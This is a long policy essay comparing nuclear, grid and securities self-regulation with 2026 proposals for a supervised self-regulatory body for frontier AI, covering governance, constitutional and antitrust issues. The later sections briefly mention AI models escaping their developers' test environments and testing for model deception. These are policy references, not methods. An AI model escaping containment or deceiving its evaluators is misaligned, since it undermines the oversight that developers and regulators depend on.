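In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators who misread their instruments cut off emergency cooling water. After about 20 minutes they understood what had happened, and the reactor survived. Nobody warned the operators of Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania plant of similar design. On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open there too, the operators made the same mistake, and about half the reactor's core melted.

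By the end of that year, the country's nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards and spread such lessons. No law required this. *Why is INPO far more effective than ...*, a blog post by Devanney that is scornful of government nuclear regulation, attributes the decision to federal liability law, which had in effect made the utilities insure one another's reactors. They could also expect a second accident to turn the public against nuclear power and close well-run plants along with badly run ones.

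A rough example shows why such a group would pay for inspectors. Suppose an accident would cost a plant's owner $1 billion and each of 50 other utilities $100 million, and a $30 million safeguard would lower the chance of the accident by one percentage point. The owner would not buy the safeguard, because it saves the owner only $10 million on average. But it saves the other utilities $50 million between them, so they would gladly fund inspectors to make the owner buy it. The main history of INPO, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from this predicament.

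Every American company that runs a commercial reactor belongs to INPO and pays it fees. INPO's staff and industry committees write its guidelines together, including *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*. The guidelines have no legal force of their own. Roughly every two years, a team of about 20 people spends two weeks at each plant. Some are experienced operators and managers on loan from other utilities. The team watches crews at work in the control room, questions staff and compares the plant's practices with the best they have seen. Devanney thinks the operators' and managers' experience made them much better inspectors than the government's, because they knew where to look.

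INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. It tells the plant's chief executive the grade but does not make it public. In the years Rees studied, INPO's president showed the chief executives every plant's grade at an annual meeting. INPO cannot fine anyone, so its influence over a weak plant comes from the chief executive's embarrassment in front of those colleagues and from insurance. The utilities' mutual insurer has used the grades to help set premiums, and a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get cover, according to Devanney.

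Secrecy encourages plant staff to be frank with the inspectors but stops outsiders from checking the grades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, receives some of INPO's reports. When a public-interest group sued for copies, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold them.

Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, showed the limits of embarrassment. INPO had criticized it for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had changed too little. In March 1987 the NRC learned that control-room operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president then wrote to the company condemning its management, and early the next year its chief executive and its president both left. Pressure from the industry helped remove the managers, but only after a government agency had closed the reactors. Lochbaum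 (2018), in *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, complains that the NRC reacted far more mildly when workers at the same plant slept on duty in 2007.

Rees, who conducted well over a hundred interviews, described safety practices before Three Mile Island as appalling and credited INPO as a powerful force for change. Plant performance also improved. American reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year around 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s.

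It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every operator joined, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, as they could for the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. The NRC tightened its rules after the accident and stationed inspectors permanently at each plant. In *NRC Safety Culture*, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), an advocacy group often critical of the NRC, credits the agency's interventions with restoring a good safety culture at several plants. Operators also gained experience. Around 2000, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold reactors to specialist companies that earned more for every extra hour the reactors ran. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram associated these changes with a gain of about 10 percent in reactors' operating performance.

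A plant that puts off a shutdown produces more electricity, so high output can also hide a danger. In the fall of 2001, NRC inspectors worried about corrosion at Davis-Besse prepared an emergency order to close the plant, but senior officials held off, partly to protect its finances, according to *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*, a summary posted by the Society of Environmental Journalists. The following February, workers found that corrosion had eaten a football-sized hole into the steel of the reactor vessel. INPO's regular visits had not prevented this either. Private and public inspectors can miss the same fault, particularly if both rely on information from the plant.

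INPO probably did real good, working alongside the NRC, which could close a plant. The NRC would have found INPO's exchange of operating experience the hardest part to replace.

### The North American Electric Reliability Corporation

The electricity industry started with voluntary rules and gave them up when they failed. In November 1965, a blackout cut power to about 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. Utilities responded in 1968 by founding the council that later became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The council published rules on matters such as reserve capacity and relied on peer pressure to enforce them.

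Utilities did not always follow NERC's rules, even though they had good reason to care about one another's conduct, since a fault on one network can overload the next within seconds. On August 14, 2003, FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the company had let grow too tall. Its alarm software had failed that afternoon, so its operators did not realize how serious the problem was. The failure spread across eight states and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power. American and Canadian investigators found that FirstEnergy had broken several of NERC's rules, but NERC could not punish it. The investigators' first recommendation was to make the rules compulsory.

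Congress authorized compulsory reliability standards for the power grid in 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certified NERC to run the new system, and the first 83 compulsory standards took effect in June 2007. They bind the companies that own or operate significant parts of the high-voltage grid, including large power stations.

Industry experts draft each NERC standard. The draft then needs a two-thirds majority in a ballot, with votes weighted among groups such as transmission owners, generators and large customers. If it passes, NERC's independent board adopts it, and FERC either approves it or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to deal with a problem but cannot write the standard itself.

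Regional organizations audit the companies, and NERC can impose fines, subject to review by FERC. Fines were originally limited to $1 million per violation per day. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to a $25 million settlement over a 2008 blackout in Florida. In 2019 NERC fined a utility, which news reports identified as Duke Energy, $10 million for 127 violations of its security standards. The fines gave companies a financial reason to trim trees and train operators, and North America did not have another cascading blackout on the scale of 2003 in the two decades that followed it.

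NERC did much worse with cold weather. In February 2011, power stations across Texas froze, and the grid operator had to cut power to millions of customers in rotation. Staff from FERC and NERC investigated and recommended that generators protect their equipment against cold, much as Texas officials had after a freeze in 1989. NERC published only voluntary guidance. After another freeze in January 2018, the investigators called for a mandatory standard, and NERC was still writing one when a severe winter storm reached Texas in February 2021.

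More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for days, and the state counted 246 deaths. Frozen equipment caused 44 percent of the unplanned failures at power stations, and fuel problems caused 31 percent. FERC approved new cold-weather standards six months later, and they took effect in April 2023, 12 years after the Texas blackouts of 2011.

The delay was not entirely NERC's fault. FERC could have ordered a standard at any time after the 2011 report. Much of the fuel shortage began with natural gas producers, whom neither NERC nor FERC could order to prepare for cold. But the voting system made delay likely. Generators would pay for heaters and insulation, while most of the harm from a blackout would fall on households. One generator's failure also didn't necessarily hurt the others. During the 2021 storm, the wholesale power price in Texas stayed for days near its cap of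 $9,000 per megawatt-hour, hundreds of times the normal level, so a company whose plants kept running could profit enormously from its competitors' breakdowns.

### The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority

Stockbrokers have regulated themselves under federal supervision since the 1930s. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left the stock exchanges wide discretion to govern themselves, and the Maloney Act of 1938 extended this approach to dealers who traded outside them. These dealers formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC, wanted the government to keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", according to an essay on applying the model to AI from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In July 2007 NASD took over the New York Stock Exchange's regulation of its member firms and became FINRA, the Financial Industry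 Regulatory Authority (SEC 2009).

A brokerage must join FINRA to deal with the public. Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* how FINRA governs its more than 3,000 members. Industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. It writes rules on many subjects, including ethics, customer protection and record-keeping. Minor rule changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger ones need public comment and SEC approval first, which often takes a few months. FINRA's examiners inspect members, and it can fine them, order them to repay customers, suspend them or bar them for life. A member can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

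The worst failure of FINRA's predecessor, NASD, concerned prices on Nasdaq, the stock market it owned. Dealers there made money from the spread, the gap between the price they paid for a share and the higher price they charged for it. They quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, so the narrowest possible spread was 12.5 cents. In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, reported that for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, dealers almost never used odd eighths such as ⅛ or ⅜. If every dealer avoids odd eighths, the spread cannot fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought and later sold 1,000 shares would then pay at least $250 in spreads instead of $125.

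NASD did little to stop the practice because its members profited from it. In August 1996 the SEC found that NASD had investigated and enforced its rules inadequately, and that dealers had exercised undue influence over it. The settlement contained 14 undertakings, including giving people from outside the industry substantial representation on NASD's board, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026). The utilities in INPO had wanted to prevent one another's accidents because they would share the losses, whereas NASD's members shared the gains from the practice and customers bore the losses.

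Outsiders caught the problem because prices on Nasdaq were public. They had no such data on Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, whose investment fraud collapsed in 2008. NASD and then FINRA had examined his brokerage firm for years without discovering the fraud. The SEC had also missed it despite repeated tips, so direct government regulation would not obviously have done better. FINRA set up a whistleblower office afterwards.

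Government control has grown steadily. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to approve and change self-regulators' rules and to review their disciplinary decisions. The Cato Institute describes the SEC as having moved from holding its power in reserve to taking a direct part in regulation. Part of the reason is constitutional. Congress can let a private body help regulate, but courts have generally required a public official to keep the final say over decisions that bind unwilling companies.

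*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* concerned an SRO's strongest sanction, expulsion. FINRA tried to expel Alpine, a Utah brokerage, through an expedited process, and Alpine sued. In November 2024, at an early stage of the case, a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a brokerage shut out of the business might not survive long enough to win its appeal. The court did not bar FINRA from expelling members after SEC review, and it did not restrict lesser penalties.

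The Cato Institute argues that a self-regulatory organization with little supervision may exercise government power without answering to the public, while close supervision brings back the approvals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. That burden is real, though perhaps smaller than Cato implies, since FINRA can still change a minor rule immediately.

FINRA now wants to return control of its board to the industry. It lists 12 board seats for public members, 10 for the industry and one for its chief executive. Under a proposal it filed on November 2, 2026, the industry would have one or two more seats than the public. The smallest permitted board, of 13, would have seven industry members, five public members and the chief executive. The industry could also hold a majority on the committees for nominations, finance and regulatory policy, but the audit committee would keep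 its public majority. Board members could serve nine consecutive years instead of six.

According to Bureaucracy Times, FINRA argues that the old conflict of interest disappeared when NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006. It adds that professional staff make the enforcement decisions and that the SEC still supervises everything. The first point is a strong answer to the 1996 scandal, because FINRA no longer owns the market on which its members trade. But members still benefit if FINRA is lenient about other things, such as the fees they charge customers. The SEC accepted comments until December 4, according to its *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking*, and must separately decide whether to release FINRA from the 1996 board requirements.

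PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, had already complained in its *FINRA Governance Review* that the industry could exert substantial control, even though public members then held 13 of the board's 24 seats. A PIABA witness later accused FINRA of appeasing brokers to survive lawsuits and calls from conservatives to fold it into the SEC, according to PIABA's *FINRA’s Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing*. The SEC's current leadership is friendlier. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, called SROs a very important part of the regulatory structure at a conference in May, as FINRA (2026) reported. The SEC has yet to decide whether to remove a safeguard that was created after a scandal 30 years ago, as the body it was meant to restrain has requested.

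### How frontier AI compares

INPO has the best record of the three, and NERC has done well at preventing cascading blackouts since its rules became mandatory. Four conditions seem to have helped, although three cases are too few to show that all four are necessary.

| Condition | INPO | NERC | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members suffer from one another's failures | Yes, through shared liability and the threat of closures | Yes in a cascading blackout; not always when power stations freeze | Weakly, since customers bear most losses |
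| Members' operations are comparable | Yes; reactors report the same events in the same way | Largely, for companies doing the same job on the grid | Partly; members range from tiny firms to global banks |
| Exclusion or punishment hurts | Yes; a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance | Cannot practically exclude a utility, but can fine it | Yes; expulsion ends a firm's brokerage business |
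| A public regulator stands behind | NRC separately licenses and inspects the same plants | FERC approves standards and reviews fines | SEC approves rules and reviews sanctions |

Whether AI developers would pay to prevent one another's accidents depends on whether they gain or lose from those accidents overall. In the nuclear example, every other utility lost $100 million. Suppose instead that an accident at one AI developer costs each rival $100 million in new regulation but brings it $150 million in business from the developer's former customers. Each rival is then $50 million better off and has no reason to fund an inspector. A much larger disaster might lead governments to shut down the whole industry, and every developer would then lose. Developers' common interest in prevention should therefore be strongest for the gravest risks, which is encouraging for a body that deals only with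 catastrophes.

However, a developer may expect such a large reward for being first that it accepts the risk. Thomas sees signs of this pressure in Anthropic's decision to abandon a safety guarantee for new models on the ground that its competitors were "blazing ahead", and in OpenAI's decision to spend less time on testing before release. He argues that compulsory membership would solve the problem, because no developer would fall behind by obeying a rule that bound all of them. FINRA does hold thousands of fierce competitors to common rules. The argument is convincing where inspectors can easily verify compliance, as with a minimum testing period, but less so for precautions that are hard to observe. Competitors may also share an interest in weak enforcement, as the case of the Nasdaq dealers shows.

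Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle to copying INPO. In the 1980s most electric utilities had regional monopolies, so one could let another's engineers inspect its reactor without giving away anything of commercial value. A researcher who spent two weeks inside a rival AI company might bring back training methods worth billions of dollars. An AI body could rely on permanent staff and bar them from joining a developer for some time after leaving, but it would then lose the recent experience that made INPO's visiting operators useful.

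Frontier models are similar enough to be given the same tests, but developers lack a counterpart to the unplanned reactor shutdown, a fairly common event that every plant counts in the same way and that indicates how well the plant is run. Incidents in which a model breaks out of its test environment might serve this purpose if developers agreed on a definition and reported every case. Sharing these reports would give developers the kind of warning that the operators at Three Mile Island needed. It is probably the part of INPO's work that would transfer most easily, since a developer can explain how a model got out without revealing how it trained the model.

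Expulsion hurts a member only if somebody refuses to deal with outsiders. Insurers refused in INPO's case, and federal law shuts outsiders out in FINRA's. A cash-rich AI developer can do without insurance, so expulsion from a voluntary club might bring it little more than bad publicity. If Congress made membership a condition of releasing frontier models, expulsion would be as serious as it is for a broker, and courts would probably require the kind of government review that Alpine won, during which a model could stay on the market. The Cato Institute suggests fixed deadlines for the agency and interim safeguards during an appeal, which would shorten but not eliminate the most dangerous period.

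Even compulsory membership in a self-regulatory organization cannot bind every AI developer that matters. Nobody can run a reactor or a large power line in secret, and each stays in one country. But a developer abroad can publish a model's weights without joining an American organization, and expelling a member that has already published would not recover the copies. The organization could control its members' decisions to publish and make the theft of their weights less likely. It could do little about models from outside its membership except help its members defend against them.

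Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, which a supervising agency could watch much more closely than the SEC watches thousands of brokers. He also doubts that large companies would use the rules to shut out newcomers, since compliance would add little to the billions of dollars that frontier models already cost. But a member that supplies a tenth or more of the body's budget is harder to discipline than one brokerage among 3,000. He accepts that the body would need independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene.

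INPO could work without a formal supervisor because the NRC had its own inspectors and the legal power to close a reactor. No US agency yet has that role for AI. The government had to fall back on export controls in June 2026, and Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. An AI body founded today would be closer to NERC before 2005, when it could find that a company had broken its rules but had no power to enforce them.

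For catastrophic risk, the most worrying precedent is NERC's slowness to require protection against cold weather. The industry had suffered the same failure before, investigators had explained how to prevent it, and the equipment needed was ordinary, such as heaters and insulation. A compulsory standard still came only after a disaster, because the companies that would pay for the remedy had a large say in writing the rule and the public bore most of the harm. AI developers may have no earlier failures to learn from before the worst accidents, and the remedies will be harder to specify. One way to reduce the delay would be to let the supervising agency impose a temporary rule whenever the industry body missed a deadline. FERC lacks this power over NERC. An AI agency would need it, along with enough technical staff to write a sensible rule without the industry's help.

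## Proposals for a self-regulatory body for frontier AI

In April 2026, Harvard law student Mark Thomas published an article arguing for a FINRA for AI, a supervised self-regulatory organization with compulsory membership. Google published a framework on the same model in June, and within three months of Thomas's article the White House chief of staff was reviewing a plan for such a body. OpenAI wanted something closer to a public regulator. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's June 2 blueprint would have strengthened the government's own testing center. It would also have written several states' AI laws into federal law, which would then have preempted (displaced) the states' own laws.

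### The plans of July to September 2026

On July 14 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a Frontier AI Standards Body that industry would fund and the federal government would supervise. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, but once the process had proved effective, they would have to go through it before deploying a model in the United States. Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026).

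Someone would have to decide when the voluntary stage had worked, and a few years without a catastrophe would prove little.

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of the story, describes an independent regulator that would vet models' safety with input from industry. Thomas names the SEC as its supervisor, but Gadinis wrote in September that it would answer to a Treasury official, so the plan may have changed over the summer. In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that a draft order creating an SRO had circulated inside the administration but had stalled. By early December, there was no public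 sign that anyone had revived it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google went ahead with work on a standards body without the government. They had been discussing it before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on September 12 for developers to coordinate on testing and audits, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed three days later that the work was under way, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

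Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a self-regulatory body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight but dropped the idea after a draft order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a member that broke the rules. The original report, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, gave a target launch date of the end of 2026 or early 2027. The Authority does not appear to have launched by early December.

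| Plan | Government's role | Must developers take part? | What follows a failed test | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Federal supervision | Not at first; later, to deploy in the US | Presumably nothing binding at first; later, no US deployment | Congress has not made it compulsory |
| Treasury-backed regulator | Supervision by the SEC or a Treasury official | Not public | Not public | Draft order reported stalled in August |
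| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | None | No | Not public | No sign of a launch |
| Thomas's supervised SRO | A Commerce Department agency approves rules and hears appeals | Yes, above a computing threshold | More tests, a blocked or suspended release, fines | Needs an act of Congress |

### When membership becomes a license

The second stage of Hassabis's plan would turn a standards body into a licensor, because a developer could not deploy a model in the United States without going through the body's review. Thomas's design has all four parts of a license. It would cover anyone maintaining a model that took at least 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) to train. The model would have to pass safety tests before deployment, even for internal use only. A developer that deployed a model that had not passed could face suspension of the model, a fine or,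 in extreme cases, a ban from the business.

In some respects this proposal goes further than a simple government license. Cloud companies could not offer a foreign model unless the SRO had certified the version they were using. Anyone who deployed a model with published weights would have to choose one from a public registry and attest, under penalty, that they had not weakened its safeguards. A private body would issue most of the permits, but federal law would make them binding.

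Libertarians like private ordering largely because a company can refuse the terms or take its business elsewhere. Compulsory membership in the only available body removes both options. The body's mistakes would bind every developer, just as a government licensing agency's would. The risk of capture could be greater than with an agency, because established companies would openly help write the rules for their future competitors.

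The remaining argument is about competence and politics. Insiders understand the models, and an SRO could afford to hire them. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. He concedes that Congress could in theory give an agency the same freedom over pay, funding and procedure, but says it has never done so. This slightly overstates the case against agencies, since some federal bank regulators are already funded by industry fees and set salaries outside the general civil service scale, though those salaries are nowhere near $1 million.

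The political argument became stronger in June, when *Trump v. Slaughter* allowed the president to dismiss the leaders of independent agencies. Under Thomas's plan, only the SRO's board could remove board members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Gadinis similarly prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. Under Thomas's plan, however, the president would still control the supervising agency, which could veto board candidates, reject the SRO's budget and write its own rules. Thomas would make the agency give reasons for its rules, take public comment on its requests and answer to the courts in a dispute. The president could still pressure the SRO, but that pressure would be easier to see and challenge.

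A libertarian could reasonably support this as the least bad form of licensing. It would be hard to defend as an alternative to licensing.

### What Congress may hand to a private body

Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, accepts parts of the case for delegation but calls it incomplete. In the abstract of his paper *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he grants that the government knows less than the developers, that its procedures can be slow or arbitrary, and that other countries may accept an independent evaluator more readily than one run by the US government alone. But he objects that self-regulation has a record of recurring failures and faces constitutional barriers.

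His essay for the Cato Institute explains how those barriers arise. Congress can let a private body publish tests, or evaluate models that developers choose to submit, because no developer has to act on the results. But if a developer needs the body's certificate to release a model, a refusal binds a company that never consented to the body's authority. The private nondelegation doctrine then requires a public official to keep the final say. The more power the body has over unwilling companies, the more supervision, fair procedure and review the courts are likely to demand.

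Those safeguards take time. Suppose the SRO tests a model for 30 days and refuses to certify it. The developer appeals to the supervising agency, which takes 60 days, and then to a court, which takes another 90. If the model stays off the market throughout, a developer whose model should have been certified loses six months. If the developer can release the model during the appeals, the public has no protection for the last 150 days, and if the developer publishes the weights in that time, a later ruling against it can't undo the release.

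Rules raise the same difficulty, and Thomas's position on them seems to have shifted. In April, Thomas suggested that updates to testing benchmarks could take effect immediately, with the agency free to suspend them afterwards. In July, Thomas wrote that the doctrine prevents any SRO rule from taking effect without government approval, and that some courts have indicated the supervisor must also be able to edit the rules. FINRA still puts minor rule changes into effect immediately, so this may remain lawful for technical updates. If it does not, an AI body would have to wait for agency approval each time it replaced an outdated test, which would remove much of the reason for delegating the work.

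Thomas accepts close supervision because he thinks an SRO also needs it to keep its members writing rules. Otherwise, their best strategy would be to write one set that satisfied the statute and then stop. He would let the agency request a rule on a particular subject by a fixed deadline and impose its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. The electricity regulator lacked this power when generators were slow to prepare for cold weather. The threat works only if the agency has enough experts to write a credible rule, and one argument for an SRO was that agencies have too few such experts.

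In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) argues that no amount of supervision would make such a regulator constitutional. Morgan is a lawyer at the free-market Washington Legal Foundation, and he bases his argument on the Constitution's Appointments Clause. Under the clause, people who exercise real executive authority must take office through a process that involves Congress, usually Senate confirmation, though Congress can let the president alone appoint less senior officers. FINRA's staff examine brokers, enforce federal securities law and write binding rules, yet none of them was appointed this way. Morgan concludes that FINRA is unconstitutional and that an AI version would be too. The foundation made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

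This is an advocate's position, and FINRA is still operating, but the argument conflicts directly with Thomas's design. Thomas favors a private board mainly because the president cannot dismiss it, whereas Morgan believes people who enforce federal law must answer to the president. Giving the agency more power over the SRO's decisions might satisfy a court worried about delegation, but it would not make the SRO's examiners properly appointed officers. Appointing them properly would make the SRO much like an ordinary agency.

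### Several bodies under several agencies

The Cato Institute proposes dividing the work among private bodies by type of risk. A body for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. These agencies already have experts in those fields, so each could supervise its own body better than a new AI regulator could supervise a single body covering every risk. Within each field, technical bodies would compete to develop better tests. The agency would set minimum requirements, compare the technical bodies' results and step in when one repeatedly missed serious risks.

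Cato would also divide the functions by how coercive they are. Private bodies would do the research, write standards, run tests and audit developers. A public-private body might issue provisional certificates or recommend fixes under published criteria. A federal agency would make any decision to compel disclosure, punish a developer or keep a model off the market, or would promptly review it before it took effect. This deals with the delegation problem more convincingly than a single SRO does, and may also meet much of Morgan's objection, because government officers would make the binding decisions. It saves time on routine testing, but a decision to block a release could still be slow.

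Cato acknowledges that this design might lead developers to forum shop, arranging to fall under whichever body they expect to be most lenient, and that the bodies might lower their standards to attract them. To limit this, Cato would have the Commerce Department's testing center define which models count as frontier models and set a minimum evaluation that no body could weaken.

Forum shopping between fields should be fairly rare for the largest general-purpose models, provided that each body has jurisdiction over the risks in its field. A model that can both find software flaws and help design a virus would need to satisfy the bodies for both cybersecurity and biology. Forum shopping is a greater danger among competing evaluators within a single field, where a developer could look for a lenient one, much as New York drivers did with emissions tests. Cato suggests that evaluators audit one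 another and that their performance be public. Cross-audits would help most if someone other than the developer chose which results to check.

Risks that fall under no existing agency are a harder problem. Cato's essay opens with models that escaped their developers' test environments, but it does not name the agency that would supervise the body responsible for preventing such escapes. If the testing center supervised that body as well as handling the thresholds and the common floor, much of the system would depend on one small office, whose independence from the White House was already in doubt by the fall.

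### Rivals agreeing to wait

A purely private body like the planned Authority avoids most of the constitutional problems because it has no public power. It does face a problem under antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell. A promise by every leading developer to hold back new models for three months could be such an agreement, even if each made it for safety reasons.

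Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini have already sued over something similar, filing a proposed class action in federal court in California on September 18 (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, largely on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis publicly supported it. Public statements of support fall short of a binding agreement, and the court has not yet decided whether there was one. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

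An agreement to wait can harm customers and still benefit the public. Suppose 50 million subscribers would value the next model at $5 a month more than the current one. A three-month delay costs them 50 million × $5 × 3 = $750 million. If the extra testing lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, it prevents $1 billion in expected harm, most of it to people who are not subscribers. But a developer that waits alone loses customers to rivals that move ahead. In July, senior employees of several developers signed a statement, cited in the complaint, that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

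Courts have not been receptive to this kind of defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work, because antitrust law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is dangerous. Technical standards are generally easier to defend than joint delays, but they can still break the law. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit packed a standards meeting with recruits to keep plastic conduit out of a national electrical code, and the Supreme Court upheld an antitrust verdict against one of them. The Authority's reported tasks do not include setting release dates, but a rule requiring every member to test for at least 60 days could delay releases across the industry.

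Congress can remove the antitrust risk by granting an exemption. Amodei acknowledged the risk in his essay and wrote that it would help if the government mediated "or at least" enabled talks between developers. Senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill earlier in the year (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The companies later approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. The administration dismissed this as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety regulation and freedom from antitrust law (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).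 Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

The suspicion is reasonable, but a limited exemption would address much of it. Congress could let developers share incident reports and agree on tests while leaving prices and release dates subject to ordinary law. If it also wanted to permit joint delays, it could have a public official approve each one and set its length. Thomas would have Congress write an exception for safety coordination into the law creating the SRO. In the meantime, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. The government could then buy AI only from companies that met the group's approved standards. This would require active help from an administration that has shown little sympathy for the companies'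 request.

### Who would control the regulator

In their Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy do not oppose a FINRA-style body in principle, but they argue that its designers have left too much undecided. Industry funding would give the body the same conflict of interest that credit rating agencies have. FINRA has tried to manage this conflict by giving public members a majority on its board, but even nominally public members can acquire interests that draw them away from the public's priorities.

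Thomas would also give independent members a majority of two or three seats. A new member would need the support of majorities of both the industry representatives and the independent members. He presents this as a way to find people the industry respects. It would also let developers block anyone they expected to be strict, so the majority would be less independent than it appears.

His funding plan is better. The SRO would charge companies that supply computing power, and they would pass the cost on to their customers, so no single developer could threaten to withhold a large part of the budget. Developers would still have some influence, because Google and some others also sell computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would go further by separating standards, testing equipment, and evaluation. Only money from outside the industry would pay for defining "safe" and "tested",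 while developers could fund shared testing equipment. This would protect the standards from the industry's money, but they would need another source of funding.

They also warn that a body with early access to every developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. FINRA's examiners never had to handle findings that were national security secrets. Thomas would exclude foreign companies from membership and build the supervising agency around the federal testing center instead of the SEC, which lacks the necessary clearances. That makes sense for classified tests, but gathering so many secrets in one place would still be risky. Cato's specialized bodies could each hold only the information they needed, although each additional body would be another target for spies.

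They are also concerned that developers now decide what outside testers can see. A voluntary Authority would not necessarily change this, but a compulsory SRO could, because its staff would audit training and monitoring as well as finished models. Thomas would also have developers appoint safety officers, who might need a license from the SRO before they could sign off on an evaluation. These officers would have professional standing outside the company and would risk it by approving a bad test. But no board or license can make up for tests that measure the wrong thing, and the Council on Foreign Relations paper describes the science of testing frontier models as unsettled. An SRO could revise its tests as that science improved, but in the meantime it might reject safe models and pass dangerous ones.

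Graham Steele, a former Treasury official writing for the liberal Roosevelt Institute, is more skeptical of self-regulation. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), he argues that self-regulators should have a narrow role and never replace public oversight. He worries that policymakers will lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors. This concern applies more to the planned Authority than to Thomas's SRO, because the Authority would have no public supervisor.

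Thomas argues that compliance costs little compared with training a frontier model, which may answer this worry for well-funded rivals. The argument is less persuasive for a small company that adapts a published model and has to prove the result is safe, so Thomas proposes testing such models at public expense. He also wants the supervising agency to decide which developers the rules cover, because otherwise the SRO's members would choose who had to pay and who could vote.

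## Strict liability and what it makes a developer do

Liability law applies to every developer, so no one has to decide who must join a regulatory body. How much care it encourages depends on the legal rule and on how many victims collect damages. It has less effect on a judgment-proof firm, one that could not pay what a court might award.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

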